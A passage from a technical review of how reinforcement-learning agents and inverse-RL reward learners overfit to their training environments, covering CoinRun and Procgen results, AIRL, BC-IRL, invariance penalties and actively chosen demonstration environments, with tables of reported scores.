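| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network's gap fell below 2 points at 4,000 levels and below 1 point at 8,000. The small network still had a gap of almost 2 points at 16,000.

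A score of 67% on new levels may overstate how well an agent has learned to play. For a later version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view of the game blanked out, and it still earned half of the maximum reward. Many levels evidently require little more than running and jumping to the right. Even a perfect score on new levels wouldn't show that an agent seeks the coin, because the coin is at the far right in those levels too. An agent that would run past the coin if it were elsewhere could score just as well.

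The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends heavily on the game. The CoinRun study also tested randomly generated mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, in which the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in their follow-up, Procgen, on 16 games, including a new version of CoinRun, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all of the games, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

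In many of the games, training on more levels eventually improved the training score as well. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mixture of easy and hard levels. An agent trained on many levels can learn a skill on the easy ones and use it on the hard ones, whereas an agent trained on a few hard levels may never get far enough to earn a reward.

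### Playing the same levels in the same order

The Procgen experiment with a fixed sequence of levels imitates Atari. Every run began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level each time it completed one. A single failure ended the run. Cobbe and colleagues used the easier setting of each game to make progress possible, but the agents still rarely got beyond the 20th level.

Almost nothing that the agents learned carried over when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels. One reason may be that the set-up offers little variety in practice, although in principle the sequence of levels has no end. An agent that completes each level nine times out of ten would reach level 20 in only 0.9^19, or about 14%, of its runs, while practising level 1 in all of them. It would spend most of its training time on the levels it already knows best, and would see little more variety than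 an agent with 10 or 20 training levels. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained on 10 mazes scored about zero or worse on new ones.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fixed order from the effect of seeing so few levels. The distinction hardly matters for Atari, since a game with a fixed order also has few levels. More importantly, a rising score in such a game can't show whether the agent is learning to play or memorising the levels.

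### How a policy memorises a level

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the fact that if an agent takes the same actions each time it plays a level, it sees the same screens and collects the same rewards. An agent that can tell which level it is in can therefore know what comes next, including things not yet on the screen.

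Recognising the level is often easy. In CoinRun, the background varies between levels and may be enough to identify one when there are few training levels. The course of play can also help. For example, only one training level may have two enemies before the first platform. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Neyshabur, Tu and colleagues (2020) change what the agent observes while keeping the underlying game the same. They find that agents can link rewards to irrelevant features of the image.

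Even with the background hidden, play would still give the agent clues about which level it is in. In many games the screen shows only part of the situation, so an agent has to remember what happened earlier to play well, and that memory also helps it identify the level.

Once the agent has recognised the level, it can follow a plan that works only there. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which human players memorise a level and race through it. A speed-runner takes a running jump towards an off-screen ledge because they know nothing dangerous is there, whereas someone new to the level would stop and look first.

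Training favours the speed-runner because it measures reward only on the training levels, where the speed-runner does better than a cautious agent. Suppose that half of all levels have a hazard beyond the jump, that stopping to look takes 10 extra steps, and that the discount factor is 0.99. If an immediate jump to a safe ledge is worth 1, a cautious agent that always stops to look gets 0.99^10, or about 0.90, in every level. The speed-runner recognises its training levels, so it jumps at once in the safe ones and stops in the others, for an average of about 0.95. If it jumps at once in half of the new levels, which it cannot recognise, and dies whenever there is a hazard, its average falls to about 0.70.

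Bertran and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy that ignores the identity of the level can never beat the best level-specific policy on the training levels, and it may do worse. They also derive a limit on the expected gap between the average score on n training levels and the average over all levels:

expected gap ≤ √(2C² × I / n).

Here C is a constant that depends on the range of possible scores, and I is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much information the policy contains about the levels that produced it. If I stays the same, using four times as many levels halves the limit. But if the policy stores the same amount of information about every level, I grows in proportion to n and the limit doesn't fall. More levels help once the agent can no longer store each one, as in the mazes with random signs.

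An ordinary agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored 9.05 on new levels and 9.14 on the 500, so it generalised better but did worse on the 500, as the theory predicts. It also took about 5 steps longer to reach the coin on the 500 levels, in runs of 45 to 50 steps. On new levels the difference was about 1.5 steps. Both differences varied a lot from level to level, so the evidence for speed-running is suggestive but not conclusive.

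### Replaying actions without looking

If a game has no randomness and always starts in the same way, an agent can replay a stored list of button presses without recognising anything. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the agent's observations don't affect its actions. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* describes memorisation as inevitable when an agent trains for long enough in a simulator with a fixed random seed.

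The Brute, the program that beat DQN on the Atari game Asterix, works this way, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence. In tests by Machado and colleagues, it averaged 1,432 points on Space Invaders against 673 for DQN. It failed on Freeway, scoring 1.1 points against DQN's 32.2, so memory was not always enough. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring procedure, it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

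As a remedy, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, in which the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. A stored plan that changes buttons 20 times then has a probability of 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of running exactly as intended. With sticky actions, the Brute's score on Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same at 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turned sticky actions on by default. They usually lowered scores there, but the stronger of two learning agents stayed ahead.

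Another common precaution is to vary the start of the game, either by doing nothing for a random number of steps or by taking over partway through a human player's game. Machado and colleagues found this less effective. The game remains deterministic after the start, so programs like the Brute still do well, and in Freeway an initial pause makes no difference.

Sticky actions expose an agent that replays actions blindly, but not one that recognises the level and responds to what it observes. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with sticky actions and random starts after training them without either. In the training mazes, scores stayed high even for agents that failed badly in new mazes.

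The recorded runs suggest why. When a sticky action pushed one agent a square off course, the agent stepped back and continued on its usual route. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table, because the agent can still find the right stored response from a slightly different position. In a new maze, the same agent stayed stuck near its starting corner for an entire run.

Starting the agent far from its usual route could expose this kind of memorisation, but not every kind. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes with random signs had learned to navigate, so they coped with new starting points. But they had memorised which objects were valuable in each maze, and moving the agent around a familiar maze doesn't test that.

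Randomness is more useful during training than as a test for overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random starts somewhat improved agents' results on new mazes, although the agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. In the CoinRun study, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training on 500 levels improved results on new levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting.

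### Familiar dangers in unfamiliar levels

A lower score in a new level may be acceptable if the agent only runs out of time. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents in new levels at least avoid dangers they have already met in training. Their mazes were 5 by 5 squares, with one goal worth +1 and one lava square worth −1. Lava looked the same everywhere and was always bad, so the agents had all the information they needed to avoid it.

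A DQN agent trained until it had mastered its training mazes still sometimes walked into lava in new ones, even after training on 1,000 mazes. Two modifications reduced these accidents considerably, even with very few training mazes. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake counted for less. The other trained a separate classifier to recognise dangerous moves and block them. With more than 100 training mazes, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the ordinary one, probably because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

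Kenton and colleagues also tested averaging in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only danger. They trained five agents on each of several sets of between 10 and 200 levels, and combining the five did not significantly reduce the number of falls. One possible reason is that a fatal move in the small mazes takes effect immediately, while a CoinRun agent lands in the lava about five steps after it jumps and can't change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suggests in its summary that five agents choosing each action together may also switch between their plans and follow none of them properly.

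With 10 training levels, adding the disagreement between agents to the average estimate still improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less when predicting 10 steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. High disagreement could prompt a request for human help, but in CoinRun this warning would often come when the agent was already in the air.

### A single training environment in 2026

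Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in agents trained on four simulated physical tasks, including balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop. Each agent trained in one environment with standard physics. The test environments changed two properties, such as the weight of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. Training scores rose and levelled off, while test scores stayed much lower.

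Their remedy changes the reward used in training. It assumes that the developer can also get scores from 25 other environments but can't see what happens in them. A company might, for example, let a developer test a program on its private network and report only the result. The agent can't train on such scores directly, so the method uses them to choose a better reward for the one environment where it can train:

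1. An ordinary agent trains in the standard environment with the true reward.
2. A search program proposes 60 altered rewards. Each adds to the true reward a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and movements, with different weights.
3. Sixty copies of the agent each train briefly in the standard environment on one of the altered rewards.
4. The 25 other environments score each copy by the true reward. The search program moves its weights towards those that did well, and the best copy becomes the starting point for the next round.

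The process runs for up to 100 rounds. The added term can change which policy is best, unlike the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. This is intended, because the best policy for the standard environment may depend too closely on that environment's physics.

Usaratniwart and colleagues compared the method with domain randomisation, which trained an agent directly on all 26 environments. The table gives average test scores over five runs.

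| Task | One environment, true reward | Domain randomisation | One environment, altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| One-legged hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Two-legged runner | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Training with the altered rewards outperformed ordinary training on every task, and it came close to or exceeded domain randomisation on three of them. Performance dropped sharply when both physical properties were well beyond 3 times their normal values.

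None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with five runs on each side, none could have been. The smallest p-value the test can give with that many runs is 2/252, or 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. On the first two tasks the method reached 0.0079, which means that all five of its runs beat all five ordinary runs.

More seriously, the altered rewards may not have caused the improvement. A full search trains 6,000 copies of the agent for about 490 million steps in total, compared with 30 million for the ordinary agent. It also repeatedly keeps the copy that does best in the 25 other environments. Some copies would do better than others by chance even if they all trained on the true reward, so selection alone might produce part of the gain. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same search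 with an unaltered reward to test it.

The method also doesn't show that one environment is enough. The agent trains in only one, but a full search uses about 600,000 test runs in the other 25, and those runs supply the variety that the training lacks. The search also needs the true reward to score these runs. A developer who had only a learned reward would have to use that instead, and any error in it would influence which policy the search selected.

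## Changing the learning method while the environment stays fixed

A designer with demonstrations from one building and no access to others can still change how a reward is learned from those demonstrations. The best-known proposals all build on maximum-entropy IRL.

### Why high rewards cluster around the demonstrations

Maximum-entropy IRL applies Boltzmann rationality to whole trajectories. If moves have no random effects, it assumes that a person takes a trajectory with total reward R with a probability proportional to exp(R). Training then looks for the reward that minimises

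−(average R over the demonstrations) + log Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The first term raises the reward of what the expert did, and the second lowers the reward of everything else.

Suppose there are two routes and the expert always takes the first. A reward gap of 1 between them gives the first route a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993, so training keeps widening the gap. The gap widens in the same way whether the second route ends one step from the goal or at the other end of the building.

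There are usually too many trajectories to add up, so the learner estimates Z from runs of its current policy. Training then lowers the reward for places the policy visits more often than the expert does, and raises it for places the expert visits more often. A flexible network can do this by giving high scores along the expert's path and low scores everywhere else.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) plots such a reward for a simple task in which a point has to move to the centre of a plane. With four demonstrations arriving from different directions, the high rewards formed an X. Rewards were uniformly low across the rest of the plane, so an agent that started there could not tell from them where the goal was.

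### Separating the reward from the layout

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) addresses a different weakness, which is that a learned reward can contain the layout of the training environment. Its method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), is meant to remove that layout from the reward.

AIRL trains a policy to act like the expert and a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert took the step is

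D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a, and f is a learned score. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2 on every step, and so f must equal log π(a|s).

If f can depend on any combination of state and action, it therefore ends up as a record of how the expert acts. For a nearly flawless expert, it approaches what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. For example, if a goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the squares one, two and three steps away have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. From the square two steps away, the advantage of moving towards the goal is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and that of moving back is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15.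 If a wall is then put in front of that square, a new agent scores zero each time it walks into the wall but −0.15 for turning back to take a detour, so it does best to stay at the wall.

Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the score into two learned functions:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping. Ideally, h learns the values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which depend on the layout, while g learns the reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The designer then discards h and trains new agents on g.

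The function g takes only the state as input because the effect of a reward for "moving right from this square" changes when someone moves a wall. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, this restriction also reduces the number of values to learn from 400 to 100, so the 300 independent facts in the expert's behaviour may be enough to determine them.

The guarantee is that g equals the true reward up to a constant. It holds under these conditions:

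- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The expert randomises as the maximum-entropy model assumes, and the learned reward reproduces the expert's action frequencies in every state.
- A chain of links connects all the states, where two states count as linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state.

The links matter because g could still contain part of a shaping term. If it does, the potential must be the same on all squares the walker can reach from a given square, or the bonus would depend on the action. A chain of links then makes the potential the same everywhere, and a constant potential is harmless.

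A maze in which the walker must change squares at every step doesn't meet this condition. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, no black square is linked to a white one. A potential of 1 on the white squares would then add a bonus of 0.9 on black squares and a penalty of 1 on white ones, without changing the best policy in this maze. In a new maze where the walker can stand still, an agent could stop on a black square and collect the 0.9 bonus at every step, forever. If the walker could stand still on even one square of the training maze, the two colours would be linked and the problem would disappear.

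Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under new transition rules. The version that also used actions did only slightly better under those rules than acting at random.

In a maze with continuous movement, agents had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Agents consistently reached the goal only with the state-only version of AIRL. Fu and colleagues also trained the methods on a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new agent trained on the AIRL reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that copies the expert without recovering a usable reward,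 produced a policy that scored −59.

These tests changed the walls and the robot's body but not what counted as success. A reward for reaching a particular location would have passed the maze test, so the result doesn't show that AIRL can distinguish a goal from its location. The restriction to states can also lower performance even without transfer. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, it reduced the score from 1,840 to 892, although it made much less difference on three other tasks.

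### Disputes over the guarantee

Several later studies found that AIRL rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to the algorithm that trains the policy. Many of those studies used soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. According to the 2024 analysis, the recovered reward then includes a term for how random the policy is in the next state, and this term depends on the training environment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend using an algorithm without this bonus to learn the reward and soft actor-critic to train the new agent.

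They also found a gap in the original proof. In their example, an agent in the middle of three states moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it can never leave the outer two. All three states are linked, but the potential can differ between them, because when outcomes are random, behaviour constrains only the average potential over the possible next states.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition, that P − I has rank |S| − 1. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. They calculate that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that poor transfer comes from the training algorithm and not from AIRL itself.

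The rank condition can't be sufficient, though. In a maze where wind carries the walker to a random square at every step, whatever move the walker chooses, the matrix has the required rank and all the squares are linked. But the expert's choices have no effect, so a learner can't infer anything about the reward from them. The condition averages over the expert's actions, which discards the differences between their outcomes that a learner needs to infer a preference. The original argument is more reliable when each action has one certain result.

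The guarantee also requires the expert's exact action frequencies, which real data can only approximate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that conditions developed for a fully known policy, including the rank test of Rolland and colleagues for two experts, cannot guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations.

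### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL addresses the X-shaped reward by changing what the reward has to achieve. The name stands for behavioural cloning IRL, after the practice of training a policy to copy an expert's actions directly. In BC-IRL, copying is only the test, and the policy itself learns from the reward. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment and updates itself to earn more of the current reward.
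2. The learner compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered the update, and changes the reward so that the next policy will match the expert more closely.

The policy explores places the expert never visited, and the reward has to guide it from there towards the expert's behaviour. On the plane with four demonstrations, the learned reward rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction.

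Szot and colleagues then trained new agents from starting positions that did not overlap with those in the demonstrations. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the AIRL reward, although the AIRL results varied widely across only three runs. With 15 million steps, the AIRL distance fell to 0.08. The AIRL reward was therefore highest in roughly the right place but made the goal hard to find.

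They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Side of the test cube | New agent, BC-IRL reward | New agent, AIRL reward | Copied policy, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100 | 96 | 86 |
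| 0.40 m | 100 | 94 | 56 |
| 0.55 m | 76 | 34 | 35 |

The training cube fills only about 5% of the largest test cube, so most targets in the test cube lay well outside the demonstrations. In that cube, a new agent trained on the AIRL reward did no better than a policy that had copied the expert. In another task, a three-fingered robot learned from a single demonstration, and the BC-IRL reward roughly halved the final distance from the target.

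BC-IRL thus seems to reduce overfitting to the particular states the expert happened to visit. However, all these tests moved the starting points or the targets and kept the robot and its physics the same, so they provide little evidence of how well a reward would work if the environment's rules changed.

### Comparing groups of demonstrations

If several people demonstrate a task, the details they differ on are less likely to be part of the goal. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) use this idea in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* to filter out accidental features. They divide the demonstrations into groups, which may come from different environments, starting positions or experts, and look for a single reward that is optimal for every group.

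The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each group, it multiplies the reward by a number w, set to 1, and measures the slope, which is how quickly the group's loss would change if w changed. The slope is zero if the reward suits the group. The penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, multiplied by a strength the designer chooses. In maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the average features in a group's demonstrations and those the learned reward predicts.

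Suppose three groups all reach the goal, but only the first walks past a window. The average for "reaches the goal" is 1 in every group, so one prediction can fit all three. The averages for "passes the window" are 1, 0 and 0, so even the best single prediction, 1/3, gives a penalty of 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.67. The network can avoid this penalty by learning features that ignore the window. Pooling the demonstrations would hide the disagreement, particularly if most of them came from the first group.

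In a small grid, Ovinnikov and colleagues gave the learner many demonstrations of one route and few of two others. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to these routes, while the penalised reward took all three into account. They then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, adding random noise to some of the expert's actions to create variety. They used these rewards to train new agents whose body weights were randomly altered. The table gives the agents' average true scores with AIRL as the underlying method.

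| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Two-legged walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| One-legged hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The reward learned with the invariance penalty did better than the reward learned without a penalty for every robot. But the smoothness penalty, which only stops the reward from changing too abruptly and needs no groups, did about as well on the hopper and the half-cheetah. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restraining the network in general, not from comparing groups.

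Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, which they name as the method's main limitation. They picked the strengths that performed best, and a designer without the true reward or a second environment couldn't choose them the same way.

The method depends on variation already in the data. If everyone walks past the window, the groups do not differ in this behaviour, so the penalty does not reduce the network's reliance on the window.

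### Rewards that no method can tell apart

The limit that Larian and colleagues proved for a single environment applies to all of these methods, but a method can still make better use of the available information. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who has demonstrations from one environment and knows which environment the agent will work in next. Designers usually estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve the estimation and planning problems together, which cancels the leading effect of one type of estimation error.

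The method does not resolve underdetermination, because the designer must fix the average reward in each state beforehand, under some chosen way of acting. In the maze with 100 squares, these averages are exactly the 100 numbers that behaviour does not determine. If the designer chooses them wrongly, more demonstrations won't correct them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error in a bound on the reward lost in a new environment. One term is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The other does not shrink with more demonstrations, and depends on how far good behaviour in the new environment relies on parts of the reward that had no effect on the expert's behaviour in training.

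The test used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 trajectories and was scored by its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. The loss was 0.18 for IRL with one training environment, 0.27 for GAIL and 0.15 for direct copying, so learning a reward from a single environment worked slightly worse than copying the expert. Spreading the 100 trajectories evenly over ten diverse environments reduced IRL's loss to 0.03. This version of IRL did not restrict the reward to depend only on the state, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from AIRL's restriction when the true reward has that form.

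Another option is to plan for the ambiguity. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose maximising performance under the worst reward in the feasible set. In the maze with three goals, this would keep an agent out of lava that the expert never approached. But the expert's walks to the top right are also consistent with a penalty on the other two goals. If the top right goal were closed, this agent would stay where it was instead of walking to the next goal, and would lose the same 0.43 as an agent that valued only the top right goal.

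In the earlier maze with the green goals, changing the method can't settle whether the reward should be for goals or for green squares. AIRL could recover g perfectly there without determining the reward for a blue goal. BC-IRL can't distinguish the two rewards because they train the same policy in that maze. The invariance penalty is also the same for both, since every group of demonstrators ends on a green goal. Which reward the network learns then depends on its design and on chance. A designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can remove it from the network's input, but the demonstrations can't provide that knowledge.

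## Experiments that learn a reward from one environment or from several

If walks through one maze don't show whether a person wants goals or green squares, the designer can collect some of the walks in a different maze. To show that this helps, an experiment has to use the same amount of feedback for one environment as for several. Otherwise an improvement might come from the extra data rather than the extra environments.

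The Jitter test comes from MAGICAL, a 2020 benchmark that predates these comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite MAGICAL as evidence that IRL methods overfit to the environment where the demonstrations were collected and then fail after minor changes to it.

In the same year, Makiievskyi and colleagues tried to measure how well learned rewards generalise, in a project for AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers. They recorded 2,000 runs in each of four Procgen games, each on a different level, using agents from various stages of training so that the runs varied in quality. They then trained reward models on between 9 and 1,000 of these runs with T-REX, a method that learns from rankings of whole runs. They expected overfitting with few runs and better rewards with many. But the learned rewards correlated erratically with the true ones, sometimes strongly negatively,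 and new agents trained on them played very badly. This was the project in which the scores mostly rose with elapsed time.

The reward models improved in various games when the team replaced the rankings with the points actually scored in each short snippet. In Fruitbot, where the player gains points for fruit and loses them for other food, the models still did not give the other food a negative score. The team also built fixed sequences of levels to imitate Atari, which could have shown directly whether repetition harms a learned reward, but they reported no solid results from them in their notes.

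### Choosing the maze that could cost most

Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which the expert acts next. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward and looks for an environment where acting on its current beliefs could lose it a lot of reward.

The regret of a policy π in environment T depends on which candidate is the true reward. Averaging this loss over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, gives the Bayesian regret BR(T, π). The learner then solves

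max over T of [ min over π of BR(T, π) ].

The inner part finds the best policy for an environment given the learner's current beliefs. The outer part picks the environment where this best policy has the largest expected loss.

In the maze with goal squares 4, 8 and 11 steps from the start, a run ends at the first one reached. Suppose that after one walk to the top right, the learner has two equally likely candidates. Both give the top right square a reward of 1. Candidate A also gives 1 to the square 8 steps away, and candidate B gives 1 to the square 11 steps away instead.

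| Possible next maze | Best policy under present beliefs | Loss if A is true | Loss if B is true | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze again | Go to the top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three squares walled off | Anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the top right walled off | Go to the square 8 steps away | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The learner therefore requests a demonstration in the third maze. It has no reason to choose an impossible maze, because no policy can do better than any other there. It also ignores uncertainty that has no consequences, such as uncertainty about the reward of a square that no good policy would visit in any available maze.

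The complete method for small mazes repeats these steps:

1. The learner draws a sample of candidate rewards from its current beliefs.
2. It averages them. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy with the lowest expected loss in any maze is the best one for the average reward.
3. For each possible maze, it calculates how far this policy falls short of the best total under each candidate, and averages the shortfalls.
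4. The expert demonstrates the task in the maze with the largest average shortfall.
5. The learner multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability of the expert's moves under that candidate, assuming Boltzmann rationality, and rescales.

Step 5 combines evidence from different mazes. Once the reward is fixed, the walks are independent, so their probabilities multiply, with each walk's probability calculated using the layout of its own maze. A candidate reward that fits the walks in one maze perfectly still gets a low combined probability if it makes the walk in the next maze unlikely.

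Step 3 could take a very long time because even a small grid allows an enormous number of layouts. When the designer can alter each square independently, Kleine Buening and colleagues build the maze with the largest loss square by square, without listing every layout. When the designer only has a collection of simulators, the learner tests a sample of them.

### Fixed, random and chosen mazes

In the maze experiment, the learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava. It saw two expert walks in each of three mazes. When the layout stayed fixed, it located only the goal in the top right corner. When the learner chose the layouts, it located all three goals and most of the lava, because the new mazes forced the expert towards goals it had not yet visited.

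Random layouts did little better than the fixed one. The program placed an obstacle on each free square with probability 0.3, and the learner again missed some of the goals. Some of these mazes had no solution, so the expert's behaviour in them revealed nothing. In others, the top right goal was still the nearest.

On a second layout, the learner with chosen mazes again found all three goals, while the learners with fixed and random mazes each found only one. Kleine Buening and colleagues then gave the random method eight mazes and kept obstacles out of the area where they could trap the expert, but the method still missed goals. This result resembles the case of the rare shortcut through lava, in which random mazes seldom contain the one feature that matters.

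Pictures of a few mazes are only illustrations, so another experiment measured the loss in randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions. The learner saw one demonstration per round for ten rounds, and its reward was tested in 500 other environments. Throughout, chosen environments led to smaller losses than random ones or a fixed one. They even did slightly better in the original environment, where the learner with a fixed environment had seen all its demonstrations.

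### Fifty trajectories, spent in different ways

Exact beliefs over rewards are impractical for a simulated robot, so Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL (AIRL). All the environments share one reward network, but each has its own shaping function to account for its layout or physics. In place of beliefs, the learner keeps a separate reward estimate from each environment visited so far. It then chooses the environment where the policy based on the shared reward does worst according to these separate estimates.

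Each separate estimate is crude because it comes from a single environment and may contain the errors that the method should remove. The learner relies on these errors differing between environments.

The tests used a maze with continuous movement, in which the agent has to collect several targets in any order, and four simulated robots. Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by adding walls to the maze or changing the robots' bodies and gravity. Every method received 50 expert trajectories:

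- With one environment, all 50 came from the original maze or robot.
- With several environments, the robots had 10 trajectories in each of five environments, and the maze had five in each of ten. The original environment was always the first, and the learner picked the others either at random or by expected loss.

They then trained a new agent from scratch on each learned reward in every test environment and scored the agent by the true reward. In the table, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The ± figures are standard errors. The last column shows the scores of a policy that copied the expert's actions in the original environment without learning a reward.

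| Task | AIRL, one environment | AIRL, random environments | AIRL, chosen environments | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 | 22 |
| One-legged hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 | 27 |
| Half-cheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 | 130 |
| Four-legged walker | −97 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −86 ± 5 | 69 |

(The copied hopper's score comes from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table gives −6, which appears to be a half-cheetah figure in the wrong row.)

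The average score is about 37 with one environment, 51 with random environments and 57 with chosen ones, excluding the four-legged walker, which no version of AIRL could learn. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from using several environments instead of one, and the rest from choosing them well.

The evidence for choosing environments is also weaker. Random environments scored slightly higher than chosen ones on the hopper and the half-cheetah, and the two scores differ by no more than about one and a half standard errors on any task. Choosing had a larger advantage in the 20 environments available for demonstrations, with 80 against 45 on the swimmer and 68 against 52 in the maze, but those 20 include the environments where the expert had acted.

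The maze experiment gives the strongest support for choosing environments rather than sampling them at random. Learning from ten random mazes gave no better result on new mazes than learning from the original alone, while ten chosen mazes raised the score by about 19 points. The lower quartile of scores on new mazes was also higher with chosen mazes, at 52, compared with 30 for either the random mazes or the original alone.

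Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers built the collection. It included one maze in which the agent could not move, another uninformative maze, and a third that closely resembled the original. The learner avoided all three in each of five runs. A random draw of nine mazes from the other 19 would include about one and a half of them on average, so about seven of the 50 trajectories would be wasted. Real collections also contain near-duplicates and uninformative environments, though perhaps not in that proportion.

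On the swimmer, plain copying beat every learned reward. It scored 130, and the imitation method GAIL scored 110, although both had seen only the original environment. The same swimming stroke evidently works with a different body or different gravity, so a learned reward could add little. Scores can exceed 100 because each expert trained for a fixed time, and some may not have found the best policy for their environment.

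Imitation also did best on the four-legged walker, where copying scored 69 and GAIL scored 75, while agents trained on the AIRL rewards did much worse than acting at random. Earlier researchers had modified this robot to make AIRL work. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the default version to see whether more environments would make up for AIRL's failure on it, but the extra environments barely helped.

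RIME, an imitation method designed to learn robustly from expert demonstrations in varied environments, scored 53 on the hopper, about the same as AIRL with several environments, but −52 in the maze. A new wall in the maze may require a different route, and copying the experts' movements is a poor way to find one.

### Why more trajectories from one maze did not help

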